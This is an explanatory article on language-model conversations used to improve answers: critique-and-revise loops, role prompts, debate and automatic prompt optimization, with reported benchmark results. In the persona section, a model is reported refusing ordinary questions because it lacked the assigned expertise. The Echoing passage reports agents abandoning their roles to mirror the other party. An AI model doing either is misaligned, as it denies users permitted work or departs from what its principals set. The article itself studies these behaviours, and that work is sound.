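# Conversations between language models as a way to improve answers: role-played critique, debate and prompt refinement

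## How a conversation between language models is set up

In a conversation between language models, a program runs a language model several times, gives each run a role, and feeds what one run writes into the next. One run might write the instructions, another the answer, and a third a list of the answer's mistakes. Or several runs might answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. People build these procedures to get a better answer than the model gives when asked once, and they often do. But the procedures also use far more computation than a single question, and there are simpler ways to use extra computation to improve an answer, so much of the research is about whether the exchange itself helps.

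### Models, instances and messages

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that developers set by training it on very large amounts of text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole output y, given an input x, as a product over its tokens:

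p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

A program turns these probabilities into text one token at a time. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens, and at zero the choice is no longer random. Because of sampling, a model can give different answers to the same question. Several methods depend on this variety, with or without a conversation. For example, *When Debate Helps* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 for both its independent answers and its standard debates.

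An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text available to the model when it writes its next message. Two instances may share the same weights, in which case they differ only in their contexts and in the random sampling of their output, so whatever makes one a reviewer and the other an answerer must be in their contexts. Most of that difference comes from the role prompt, the instruction that tells an instance what part to play, for example to look for errors without correcting them.

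An "instance" of a model generally does not persist from one turn of a conversation to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface that programs use to reach its Claude models keeps no memory between requests by default. The program sends the full history again each time, and it may include messages attributed to the model that the model never wrote. In practice, then, "the answerer" is a list of messages that a program stores and can edit.

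Each message in the list has a label, called its message role, which the application sets. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for those from whoever built the application, user for a person's input, assistant for the model's own text, and tool for the output of other programs. None of them stands for another language model, so a program that passes a reviewer's text to an answerer has to give it one of these roles, usually user. Under the *Model Spec*, a model should treat plain text in a user message as an instruction, while instructions inside quoted text or tool output have no authority by default. Whether the answerer should treat a review as instructions can therefore depend on how the program inserts it.

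In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the code that does the pasting the harness. It builds the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the task's progress. Welleck and colleagues treat such a program as a composition of functions. In their example, one call to the model outlines a story, another fills in the sections, and another revises the result to the right length. The calls share only the text that the harness copies between them.

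### A worked exchange

Suppose a user types, "ten tablets, one every 8 hours, first one Monday 8am, when's the last?" The harness uses the same model for all three roles (prompt writer, answerer and reviewer).

The program calls the prompt writer first. This model's context contains a role prompt followed by the user's words. Under the role prompt, the model must write clear instructions for another model without answering the question. It writes: "A patient takes ten tablets, one every eight hours, starting at 8 am on Monday. Work out how long the course lasts, then give the day and time of the last tablet."

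The answerer's context holds only this text, without the user's original wording or the prompt writer's role prompt. The answerer writes that ten tablets at eight-hour intervals take 80 hours, and that the last one therefore falls at 4 pm on Thursday.

Next the harness opens a context for the reviewer that contains a role prompt ("Look for errors. Do not rewrite the answer. If you find none, reply PASS"), the user's original question and the answer. The reviewer objects that the patient takes the first tablet at hour zero, so ten tablets have nine gaps between them, and the answer of 80 hours includes one gap too many.

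The harness now calls the answerer again, with a context that holds the instructions, the answerer's first attempt under the assistant label, and the review under the user label. The answerer multiplies nine by eight, gets 72 hours, and correctly answers 8 am on Thursday. The harness then makes a last call to the reviewer, with the question and the new answer. The reviewer replies PASS, and the loop stops after five calls in total. The user sees only one line of text.

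The whole procedure fits in a few lines, where `ask` sends text to the model as a fresh context and returns what the model writes:

```
instructions = ask(prompt_writer_role + question)
answer = ask(instructions)
repeat up to 3 times:
    review = ask(reviewer_role + question + answer)
    if review == "PASS": return answer
    answer = ask(instructions + answer + review)
return answer
```

Small decisions in these lines affect the result. The reviewer gets the user's question, not the prompt writer's version of it, so it may catch a distortion that the rewriting introduced. The phrase "how long the course lasts", for example, arguably encouraged the mistake about the gaps. The limit of three rounds guarantees that the loop ends, but if the third review is still unfavorable, the program returns a final revision that no reviewer has checked. PASS means only that the reviewer found no problems.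 If the reviewer had made the same mistake as the answerer, it would have approved the incorrect answer of 4 pm on Thursday.

Published loops look much like this one. In Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a sample program for developers, one call writes code and another grades it as PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL. The writer gets all its earlier attempts and the latest feedback, while the grader gets only the task and the newest attempt. The program has no limit on rounds and runs until it receives a PASS. In the sample run, the grader's feedback described the first attempt's core algorithm as correct and efficient but still called for better error handling and documentation, so a demanding role prompt can prolong a loop well after the main problem is solved. AWS's *Evaluator reflect-refine loop patterns*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, adds a retry limit as another way to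 stop.

A model can also rewrite the prompt between attempts. In *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025), a rewriter model receives the old prompt and feedback on how it performed, then returns a new prompt for the next attempt. In multi-agent debate, all the instances have the same role. Each answers the same question, and the harness then shows it the others' answers and asks for a new one. In *When Debate Helps*, the prompt for each round contained the instance's own previous response and shortened versions of its peers' responses. Reasoning that the harness leaves out of the prompt cannot influence the next round, however good it was.

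### What one model can do alone

A conversation between models should be compared with a fair baseline, because a weak one is easy to beat. The weakest baseline is a single call in which the model gives its answer without writing out any reasoning.

In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) did this by including a few worked examples in the prompt. This helps partly because the model performs a computation for every token it writes, so a problem that needs more steps can receive more computation. The steps also become part of the context for what follows. On the tablet question, a model that lists each of the ten times will probably not miscount the gaps.

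Many current models write a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they reply, and developers can ask for more or less of it. This has made it less clear what counts as "one direct answer". In one of Anthropic's examples, a request to Claude Opus 5.5 for a single letter used 32 output tokens because thinking was on, although the request had not mentioned it. A higher output limit doesn't guarantee a matching increase in thinking. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave single models ten times the usual output limit and told them to try several approaches and verify the result. Ministral, one of the small models in the test, wrote only about twice as much as before (1,536 tokens against 786 on a set of hard exam questions) before stopping on its own. Experimenters therefore have to measure longer thinking by the tokens the model used rather than by the limit.

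Self-consistency samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set it out in three steps: prompt the model to reason step by step, sample many outputs where one would normally take a single greedy one, and count the final answers while ignoring the reasoning that led to them. If the m samples end in answers a₁, …, a_m, the method returns

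â = the answer a for which the number of samples with aᵢ = a is largest.

With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. No instance read another's work. The method assumes, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states, that different sound lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. Voting fails when too many samples make the same mistake. If a model miscounts the gaps between the tablets in six samples out of ten, the wrong answer, Thursday afternoon, wins the vote. Wang and colleagues note another limit, that the answers have to come from a fixed set so that a program can count them. This excludes essays, because no two are the same.

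Best-of-n selection avoids the counting problem. The program samples n outputs, gives each a score v(y), and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer may be a separate model trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, or one that predicts which text people will prefer, so the method also works for essays. The quality of the result depends on the scorer's accuracy. Welleck and colleagues warn that as n grows, the search may find outputs that the scorer overrates, in which case the extra samples raise the score without improving the answer.

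The tablet exchange uses five calls, so the natural comparison is with five independent samples and a vote. This is an equal-budget comparison, a test in which the conversation and the single-model method may use the same amount of a stated resource. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three instances debating for three rounds with nine independent samples, and the debate's advantage over a single answer disappeared. Equal numbers of calls can still require different amounts of computation, because instances in a conversation also have to read what the others wrote. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched its methods by tokens instead. A claim that conversation wins on an equal budget is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which resource was matched.

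### Where the idea came from

The idea of a mind as a group in conversation is older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described human intelligence as the product of many simple parts, called agents, each mindless on its own. The book was more an inspiration than a source of methods, because Minsky's agents were far simpler than a language model, which can answer a whole question alone.

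Debate between AI systems began as a safety proposal. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, suggested training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Language models could not yet sustain such an argument, and the paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits.

By 2023 the models were good enough to converse, and several groups had them do so to improve their answers. *Self-Refine* (2023) used one model with three prompts, one to write an output, one to give feedback on it and one to refine it, with no further training. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT read one another's answers and update their own, and reported better arithmetic and fewer false facts.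 They cited Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* as an inspiration.

As a result, the word "debate" now refers to two things, which Qian (2026) distinguishes in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* In debate for answer generation, participants work toward a group answer and are supposed to change their minds when a peer has the better argument. Debate for oversight is meant to inform a judge who may be unable to produce or check the answer unaided, and a debater can lose by changing position. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii as a holiday destination halfway through should forfeit the game, since the opponent's case against Alaska has succeeded.

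Evidence that conversation makes models' answers more accurate is weak evidence that it helps people check those answers, and vice versa. A group of models might reach a more accurate answer through a discussion whose transcript helps nobody check it. In MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, which presented the method of Du and colleagues, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist who was not involved in the work, asked whether people would judge a model's answers better after seeing the deliberation. Accuracy scores for the final answers do not measure this. The proposal of Irving and colleagues also differs in when the debate has to happen. They wanted debates mainly for training, and the trained system can answer without one.

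## Giving a model a role, and what the role changes

People use "role" to mean either a persona or a function. A persona describes who the model should speak as, such as "You are a physicist". A function is the part an instance plays in the procedure. The instance has its own task, or it has information, tools or a goal (such as defending one answer against another) that the other instances lack. In the tablet exchange, the reviewer's function was to look for errors in the finished answer. Adding "You are an experienced pharmacist" to its role prompt would also have given it a persona.

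A persona adds no facts to the context, and instances of one model share the same weights, so an instance told to act as a pharmacist has had no training that the others lack. At most, the persona makes the model use more of what it already learned. Assigning an instance a function, however, can change what it can detect. Many systems assign both a persona and a function, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

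### CAMEL: a model in the user's seat

In an ordinary chat, a person decides what to ask the model next. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had a second instance of the model do this instead. Both instances were gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time.

A person supplies a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, the assistant is a Python programmer, and the "AI user", which directs the assistant, is a stock trader. First, another instance of the model, the task specifier, makes the idea concrete. Its prompt names both roles, asks for a more specific task and encourages imagination. It proposed a bot that watches social media for comments about a stock and trades on whether they are positive or negative. The person had not mentioned social media, so the task specifier set part of the goal as well as the wording.

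The harness then gives each of the two instances a role prompt as its system message. The prompts largely mirror each other: the assistant's prompt tells it that it is the programmer and "I" am the trader, and the other prompt reverses this. The trader must give one instruction at a time in a fixed format, and must not ask questions. The programmer must start each reply with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." From then on the two prompt each other. If M_t is the record of instructions and solutions so far, U the AI user and A the assistant, each round consists of

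I_t₊₁ = U(M_t)
S_t₊₁ = A(M_t, I_t₊₁)
M_t₊₁ = M_t ∪ {(I_t₊₁, S_t₊₁)}

In the example, the trader tells the programmer to install the necessary libraries, receives commands to install three of them, and then asks for the code that imports them.

Only the job titles in these prompts are personas. Most of the text describes functions, and Li and colleagues report four ways the models failed to perform them. Sometimes the assistant started giving instructions and the user followed them. Sometimes the assistant repeated an instruction without carrying it out, or promised to do something ("I will...") and didn't do it. Some pairs got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye, occasionally while remarking that they were stuck. Lines such as "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" are meant to prevent these failures. The program also ends the conversation if the assistant issues an instruction or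 if the user fails to issue one for three rounds. It stops, too, when the user writes an agreed end marker, when either instance runs out of context, or after 40 messages. The message limit controls cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length because every call rereads the history.

On 100 tasks, human raters preferred CAMEL's solution to a single gpt-3.5-turbo answer in 76.3% of 453 votes, and preferred the single answer in 10.4%. I think this is weak evidence that role-play helps, because GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into the final solution, while the single answer was not edited. The conversations also used far more computation, and the comparison did not include conversations without the personas.

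Later models still lose track of their roles. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, each with its own instructions, tools and goals. They looked for "echoing", in which one agent abandons its role and mirrors the other, as when a customer's agent starts talking like the hotel's. Rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, and GPT-5 had the lowest average. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

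The failure typically began around the seventh or eighth turn. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not eliminate the failure. Requiring every message to include the sender's role in a separate field worked better, reducing the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this way. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal, so a developer who counted only completions would have missed the problem. A short critique-and-revise loop is probably less prone to this failure, because the reviewer never sees a long conversation that it could start to imitate.

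### What a persona does to an answer

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested that developers give models personas. In *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas make answers more accurate in six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, with 25 attempts per question under each prompt. The personas included world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

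No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond. Matching the expert to the question, such as using a "physics expert" for physics, did not help either. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed modest gains from five of them (8.9 percentage points for the engineering expert). The three personas with little knowledge often lowered scores, and all three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA. The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues treat as a quirk of that model. When told to be an expert in an unrelated field, the same model refused to answer in about 10 of 25 trials per question, usually saying it lacked the expertise.

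The baseline prompt, however, already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the study compares specific expert personas with a generic flattering one. But a test on two smaller models supports the same conclusion. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, tried seven roles, from mathematician to skeptic, on five sets of questions. Averaged over the roles, accuracy went from 65.92% to 66.61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.72% to 69.79% for Qwen3 8B.

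A persona that barely changes a model's average score can still disrupt its performance on particular tasks. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave three models personas unrelated to the work, such as a religion, a gender or a place of origin. Results on operating-system and database tasks usually changed by 2 to 5%, but DeepSeek V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it was told it was from Africa. Cao and colleagues attribute such shifts to stereotypes, which may be part of the cause. However, the persona came in a two-message exchange that the baseline lacked, and all six racial and geographic personas lowered the other two models' card-game scores, so some of the drop could come from the exchange itself.

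All of these tests have answers that a program can score. Many requests do not, and a persona can affect the answer more in those cases because the model must decide what to include and how much detail to give. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (November 2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role and then asked for something substantial. They wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word count or a fixed closing phrase. Another model then played the user and extended each version into a conversation of three to five turns. A judge model scored the replies against the same checklist for both versions, and a program checked the constraints.

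Adding a persona raised the four Qwen3.5 models' scores for expert depth by 18 to 20 points (as a percentage of the scale) and their scores for producing a complete, usable document or program by 12 to 16. GPT-5.4 gained 8 and 10 points, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B gained little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse on both measures. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request for code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries raised the depth score from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The reply with the persona included, for example, a warning that the standard aggressive use of fluids could be dangerous after a brain injury.

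All eight models followed the explicit constraints less often when given a persona, by 17 to 30 points. Adjusting for length left this effect almost unchanged, so longer replies do not explain it. The personas also led to slightly more unsupported statistics, names and citations, but this effect disappeared after the same adjustment, so it seems to come from the longer replies.

The main weakness of the study is that the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the eight models tested and played the simulated user. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs, the gains in depth and completeness held up, but whether factual correctness rose or fell depended on the judge. The loss in following constraints can be measured without a judge, and I find it the most relevant result for anyone building a harness. The loop in the tablet example stops only if the reviewer's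 reply is exactly PASS, so a reviewer given the role of "distinguished professor" will keep it running if it adds any remarks. It is somewhat reassuring that the loss was smaller for constraints on a reply's outer structure than for those on its content.

### Whether the roles need separate instances

If the roles share a model and differ only in their prompts, one instance could perhaps play them all in turn. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a paper from January 2026, prove a version of this. They consider a workflow in which every role runs on the same model b. At step t, a routing rule picks a role i_t, and the model writes a message m_t from that role's prompt p and the history h so far:

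m_t ~ b( · | p_(i_t), h_t₋₁)

The alternative is a single conversation in which the harness replaces the system message with the next role's prompt before each step. The proposition is that both procedures give the same distribution over transcripts, meaning that any complete record of the conversation is equally likely under either. It has three conditions:

- Tools always have the same effect when given the same input.
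- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs.
- The model's output is deterministic, or both procedures use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both procedures start from the same task. Suppose that, up to some step, every possible history is equally likely under both. The routing rule sees only that history, so it picks the next role with the same probabilities. The model then receives the same text in both cases and therefore assigns the same probabilities to its next message, and any tool it uses returns the same result. So the histories are equally likely one step later too, and the argument repeats until the conversation ends. (The third condition is stronger than necessary. Shared random numbers make the transcripts match word for word, but for equal distributions it is enough to sample with the same settings.)

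This is less surprising than it sounds, since an instance is nothing more than weights and a context. The practical argument is about cost. While a model reads text, it can store intermediate results for each token in what engineers call a key-value cache, and reuse them if the next call begins with the same text. Let L_t be the length of the text visible at step t, ΔL_t the part added since the previous step, and g_t the cost of writing the message. Then, roughly,

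cost of separate instances ∝ Σ (L_t + g_t)
cost of one cached conversation ∝ Σ (ΔL_t + g_t)

If a task is 1,000 tokens long and three roles each write 500 tokens, separate instances process 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 input tokens, or 4,500 in total. The cached conversation processes 1,000, 500 and 500, or 2,000 in total.

The cached results for each token depend on everything before it, so replacing the system message at the top makes the rest of the cache useless. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues instead appended each new role prompt to the end of the conversation, in effect as a user message, and left the earlier ones in place. This preserves the cache, but each role's context now also includes the previous roles' prompts. The proof therefore no longer applies exactly, and experiments are needed to tell whether the merged version performs as well.

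The experiments used workflows from two automatic design methods, the existing AFlow and the paper's own OneFlow. In OneFlow, one model proposes workflows and another cuts their cost. The method tends to find designs with fewer roles and longer prompts. The table gives scores for GPT-4o mini on programming (HumanEval, MBPP), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) and questions about texts (HotpotQA, DROP).

| Benchmark | One step-by-step answer | AFlow, separate instances | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate instances | OneFlow, one conversation |
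|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 73.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 50.9 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 71.2 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Merging the roles into one conversation did not reduce accuracy for OneFlow's workflows. For AFlow's, it usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but the drop on HotpotQA, from 72.1 to 68.4, is far larger than the variation between runs and leaves the workflow less accurate than a single answer, so the extra context can reduce accuracy. The savings are also less certain than the formula suggests. The cost of running AFlow on HotpotQA fell from $1.44 to $0.53, but that figure assumes ideal caching. When the team ran Qwen3 8B on their own hardware, AFlow took 53.5 seconds per HumanEval problem in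 one conversation and 55.0 with separate calls, while OneFlow was slightly slower in one conversation.

A model can also play all the roles in a single reply. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, had GPT-4o-mini write labeled sections, such as a draft, a critique and a corrected version, in one call instead of three or four. This used 54% fewer tokens on average. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both versions scored 100% on HumanEval, but the test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so these scores are weak evidence that the critique remained as useful in a single call.

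### Private context and different models

The proposition assumes that every role sees the same history. Many procedures break this assumption by design, including self-consistency and the first round of multi-agent debate. Li therefore lists independent sampling and private information among what a single agent cannot reproduce. Li also includes adversarial debate, which seems too broad to me, because an instruction to attack an answer is just part of a role prompt. If both sides use the same model and see the whole transcript, the proof covers them.

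*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer benefits from having the context in which a text was produced. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session, with only the finished text, scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the errors a reviewer finds with how many of its complaints are justified. Reviews in the session that had produced the text scored 27.1%, not significantly different. A second review in that same session scored only 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh one, although the two also differed in the language of the review. Song had first reported a wider advantage for fresh sessions, but withdrew that claim after averaging over repeated runs and excluding one with unverifiable records.

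A role can also withhold specific information from the model playing it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which two instances propose quotations for or against a claim. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which instance proposed it or which side it was meant to support. A program accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's, and derives the verdict from the accepted quotations.

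On 300 claims with the same evidence, a single call to a small model was right 186 times. Letting the procedure overrule that answer whenever the procedure reached a verdict raised the total to 195, but a majority vote over five calls to the same model got 196 right at a similar cost. On its own, the procedure got at most 164 right, because it declined to decide on almost half of the claims. Its outcomes depended heavily on which model was the auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations, so a developer with one strong model should probably not use it as a proposer.

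The proposition also doesn't cover teams of different models, since no single set of weights can stand in for all of them. Early evidence that such teams help is mixed. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer from another model family produced the only significant gain in accuracy, but Pavlíček and colleagues found that an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts more reliable.

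## The prompt writer: rewriting instructions with feedback

A prompt writer can work on a single question, as in the tablet exchange, or on a whole task, such as finding one instruction that works for sorting most of a company's thousands of customer emails. Work on a whole task is easier to check, because people can supply examples with known answers and a program can count how many the answerer gets right under each version of the prompt. Nobody yet knows the right answer to a user's new question, so a program has no direct way to tell whether a rewritten version is better than the original.

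### Rewriting one question

The mildest change is to rephrase the question while keeping its meaning. This may help when the original is garbled or doesn't say what form the answer should take. But a prompt writer that shares its weights with the answerer can't add knowledge the answerer lacks, and tidier wording helps little if the answerer can already interpret the original.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a prompt's wording matters less than one might expect. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pipelines in which one model instance processed the input and a second wrote the final output. They tried ten prompts for each instance on question answering, programming and summarization, with two models. The choice of prompt for the first instance explained less than 1% of the variation in scores in every combination of model and task, while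 the difficulty of the questions explained 19 to 91%. Every version included the first instance, so the experiment didn't test whether having one helped.

Adding missing detail can change the answer much more, for better or worse, because the prompt writer has to guess. CAMEL's task specifier made such a guess when it added that the trading bot should watch social media.

When neither instance has the information needed, the only way to get it is to ask the user. "When's the last?" could mean the time of the last tablet (8 am on Thursday) or the time its eight hours run out (4 pm). A prompt writer could ask which one the user means, which would take the user a few seconds to answer. To avoid needless interruptions, the harness could have the answerer work through both readings first and ask only if the results differ.

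### The cycle of testing and rewriting

For a whole task, the search has a measurable goal. Let x be a question from the task, y its known answer, M(p, x) what the answerer writes under prompt p, and μ a score between 0 and 1. The program looks for

p* = the prompt p with the highest average of μ(M(p, x), y) over the task's questions.

No formula predicts which words will raise this average, so the program has to try prompts and measure them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The program runs the current prompt on a training set and collects the questions the answerer got wrong. It gives the prompt and the failures to another instance, which writes revised versions. The program scores these on a separate validation set, keeps the best and repeats the cycle, in this case up to three times. Finally, it scores the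 final prompt on a test set not used in the search. Many methods add a step before the rewriting, in which a model describes what is wrong with the prompt.

Suppose the task is to answer questions about schedules, and the prompt is "Work out the answer to the scheduling question." The answerer puts the last of the ten tablets at 4 pm on Thursday instead of 8 am. It also says that if buses leave every 20 minutes from 9:00, the sixth leaves at 11:00 (the right answer is 10:40). The written feedback might be: "Both answers are one interval too late. The prompt doesn't point out that the first event happens at the start." The prompt writer proposes two revisions:

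- "Subtract one from the number of events, then multiply by the interval."
- "List each event with its time, beginning with the first, and then answer the question asked."

Both instructions fix the two training failures. Suppose the validation set also includes a question about how long ten tablets will protect a patient if each works for eight hours. The answer is 80 hours, but the rule about subtracting one gives 72. The program therefore keeps the instruction to list the events, a choice it could not have made from the training failures alone.

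The prompt rewriting happens before anyone uses the system. Afterwards each answer takes one model call, though often with a longer prompt, whereas a critique-and-revise loop makes extra calls for every question.

### From guessing instructions to passing back criticism

The first well-known method of this kind, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), used no written feedback. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asked what instruction could have produced them. APE scores the proposed instructions on training examples and keeps the best. On 24 simple language tasks, its instructions did as well as human-written ones or better. An optional step asks for variations on the best proposals, but more rounds barely changed the top score, so they left the step off by default.

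Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, added the diagnosis. Their method, ProTeGi, shows a model four errors at a time and asks for reasons why the prompt could have caused them. They call these reasons "gradients", by analogy with the quantities that guide the training of a neural network, but they are ordinary sentences. A second call edits the prompt to fix each problem, and a third paraphrases the results. The program keeps four prompts for the next round rather than one. To save calls, it doesn't test every candidate equally. In one version, the next candidate it tests is the one with the highest value of

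Q(p) + c · √(log t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) the number of examples already spent on it, t the round and c a constant. Promising prompts get more tests, and so do prompts that the program has hardly tried.

Averaged over four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat the starting prompt by 15.3% and an APE-style search by 3.9%, using an early-2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. But some of its rewrites were bad. One starting prompt told the model to answer Yes if a politician's statement was a lie, and the feedback was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases. The rewrite mentioned biases, but it also told the model to answer Yes if the statement was true, which reversed the labels. Another prompt was for detecting attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards, and the model had missed a message about child grooming. The rewrite changed the task to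 detecting messages about child grooming. Rewrites need to be scored because even sensible feedback, as in the first case, can lead to a bad prompt.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that gives the prompt writer a list of earlier prompts sorted by score and a few sample questions, but no criticism. The prompt writer has to infer from the list what makes a prompt work. For Google's PaLM 2-L, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on grade-school math word problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, and no instruction scored 34.0%. The winning prompt contains no information about the task and mostly gets the model to write out its reasoning, which many current models do without being told.

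*TextGrad* (2024) deals with systems in which model calls feed into one another. It starts from criticism of the final output and works backward. At each step, a model receives an output, the text used to produce it and the criticism of that output, then criticizes the earlier text. In the tablet exchange, the objection about the extra gap would become a criticism of the answerer's 80 hours, and then of the phrase "how long the course lasts" in the prompt writer's instructions.

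Such methods assume that the prompts in a pipeline are worth improving together, but in the pipelines Zhang and colleagues tested, a developer could have improved each prompt separately. Each of the two model instances had ten possible prompts, and the best prompt for one did not depend significantly on the other's prompt in any of the six conditions. Zhang and colleagues expect separate improvement to fail in pipelines with feedback loops, which include most conversations in which a reviewer sends an answer back.

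### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines written diagnosis with a different way of deciding which prompts to keep. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that a score leaves out most of what happened in a run. For example, a program that fails to compile scores zero, but the compiler's error message shows why it failed.

The method divides the examples into a feedback set and a selection set. Each round then goes as follows:

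1. The program picks a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt. If the system has several instances with different prompts, it works on one of them at a time, in rotation.
2. It runs the system on a few feedback examples and records the trace: the reasoning, any tool calls and their results, the score, and any text that the scoring produced.
3. A model reads the current prompt and the trace, works out which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, and writes a new version.
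4. The program runs the new version on the same few examples. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool, and the program scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The pool matters because a search that always rewrites the current best prompt tends to get stuck. GEPA records the highest score that any prompt has achieved on each selection example, and keeps the prompts that match it on at least one. It then discards any prompt that another equals or beats on every example. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only 3. GEPA discards C because A also solves example 3, but keeps B because no other prompt solves example 4. The chance that a prompt is rewritten next is proportional to the number of examples on which it is among the best,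 so A has a 3 in 5 chance and B a 2 in 5 chance. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. They used GRPO, which samples several outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task (a rollout is one run of the system on one example), while GEPA used 3,936 on average. The table gives test scores. HotpotQA and HoVer require a system to search for several documents, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AIME and LiveBench-Math test mathematics. In PUPA, the system removes private details from a user's request before it consults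 an outside model, so GEPA improves the standing instructions of a prompt writer that works on one question at a time.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, start | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, start | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
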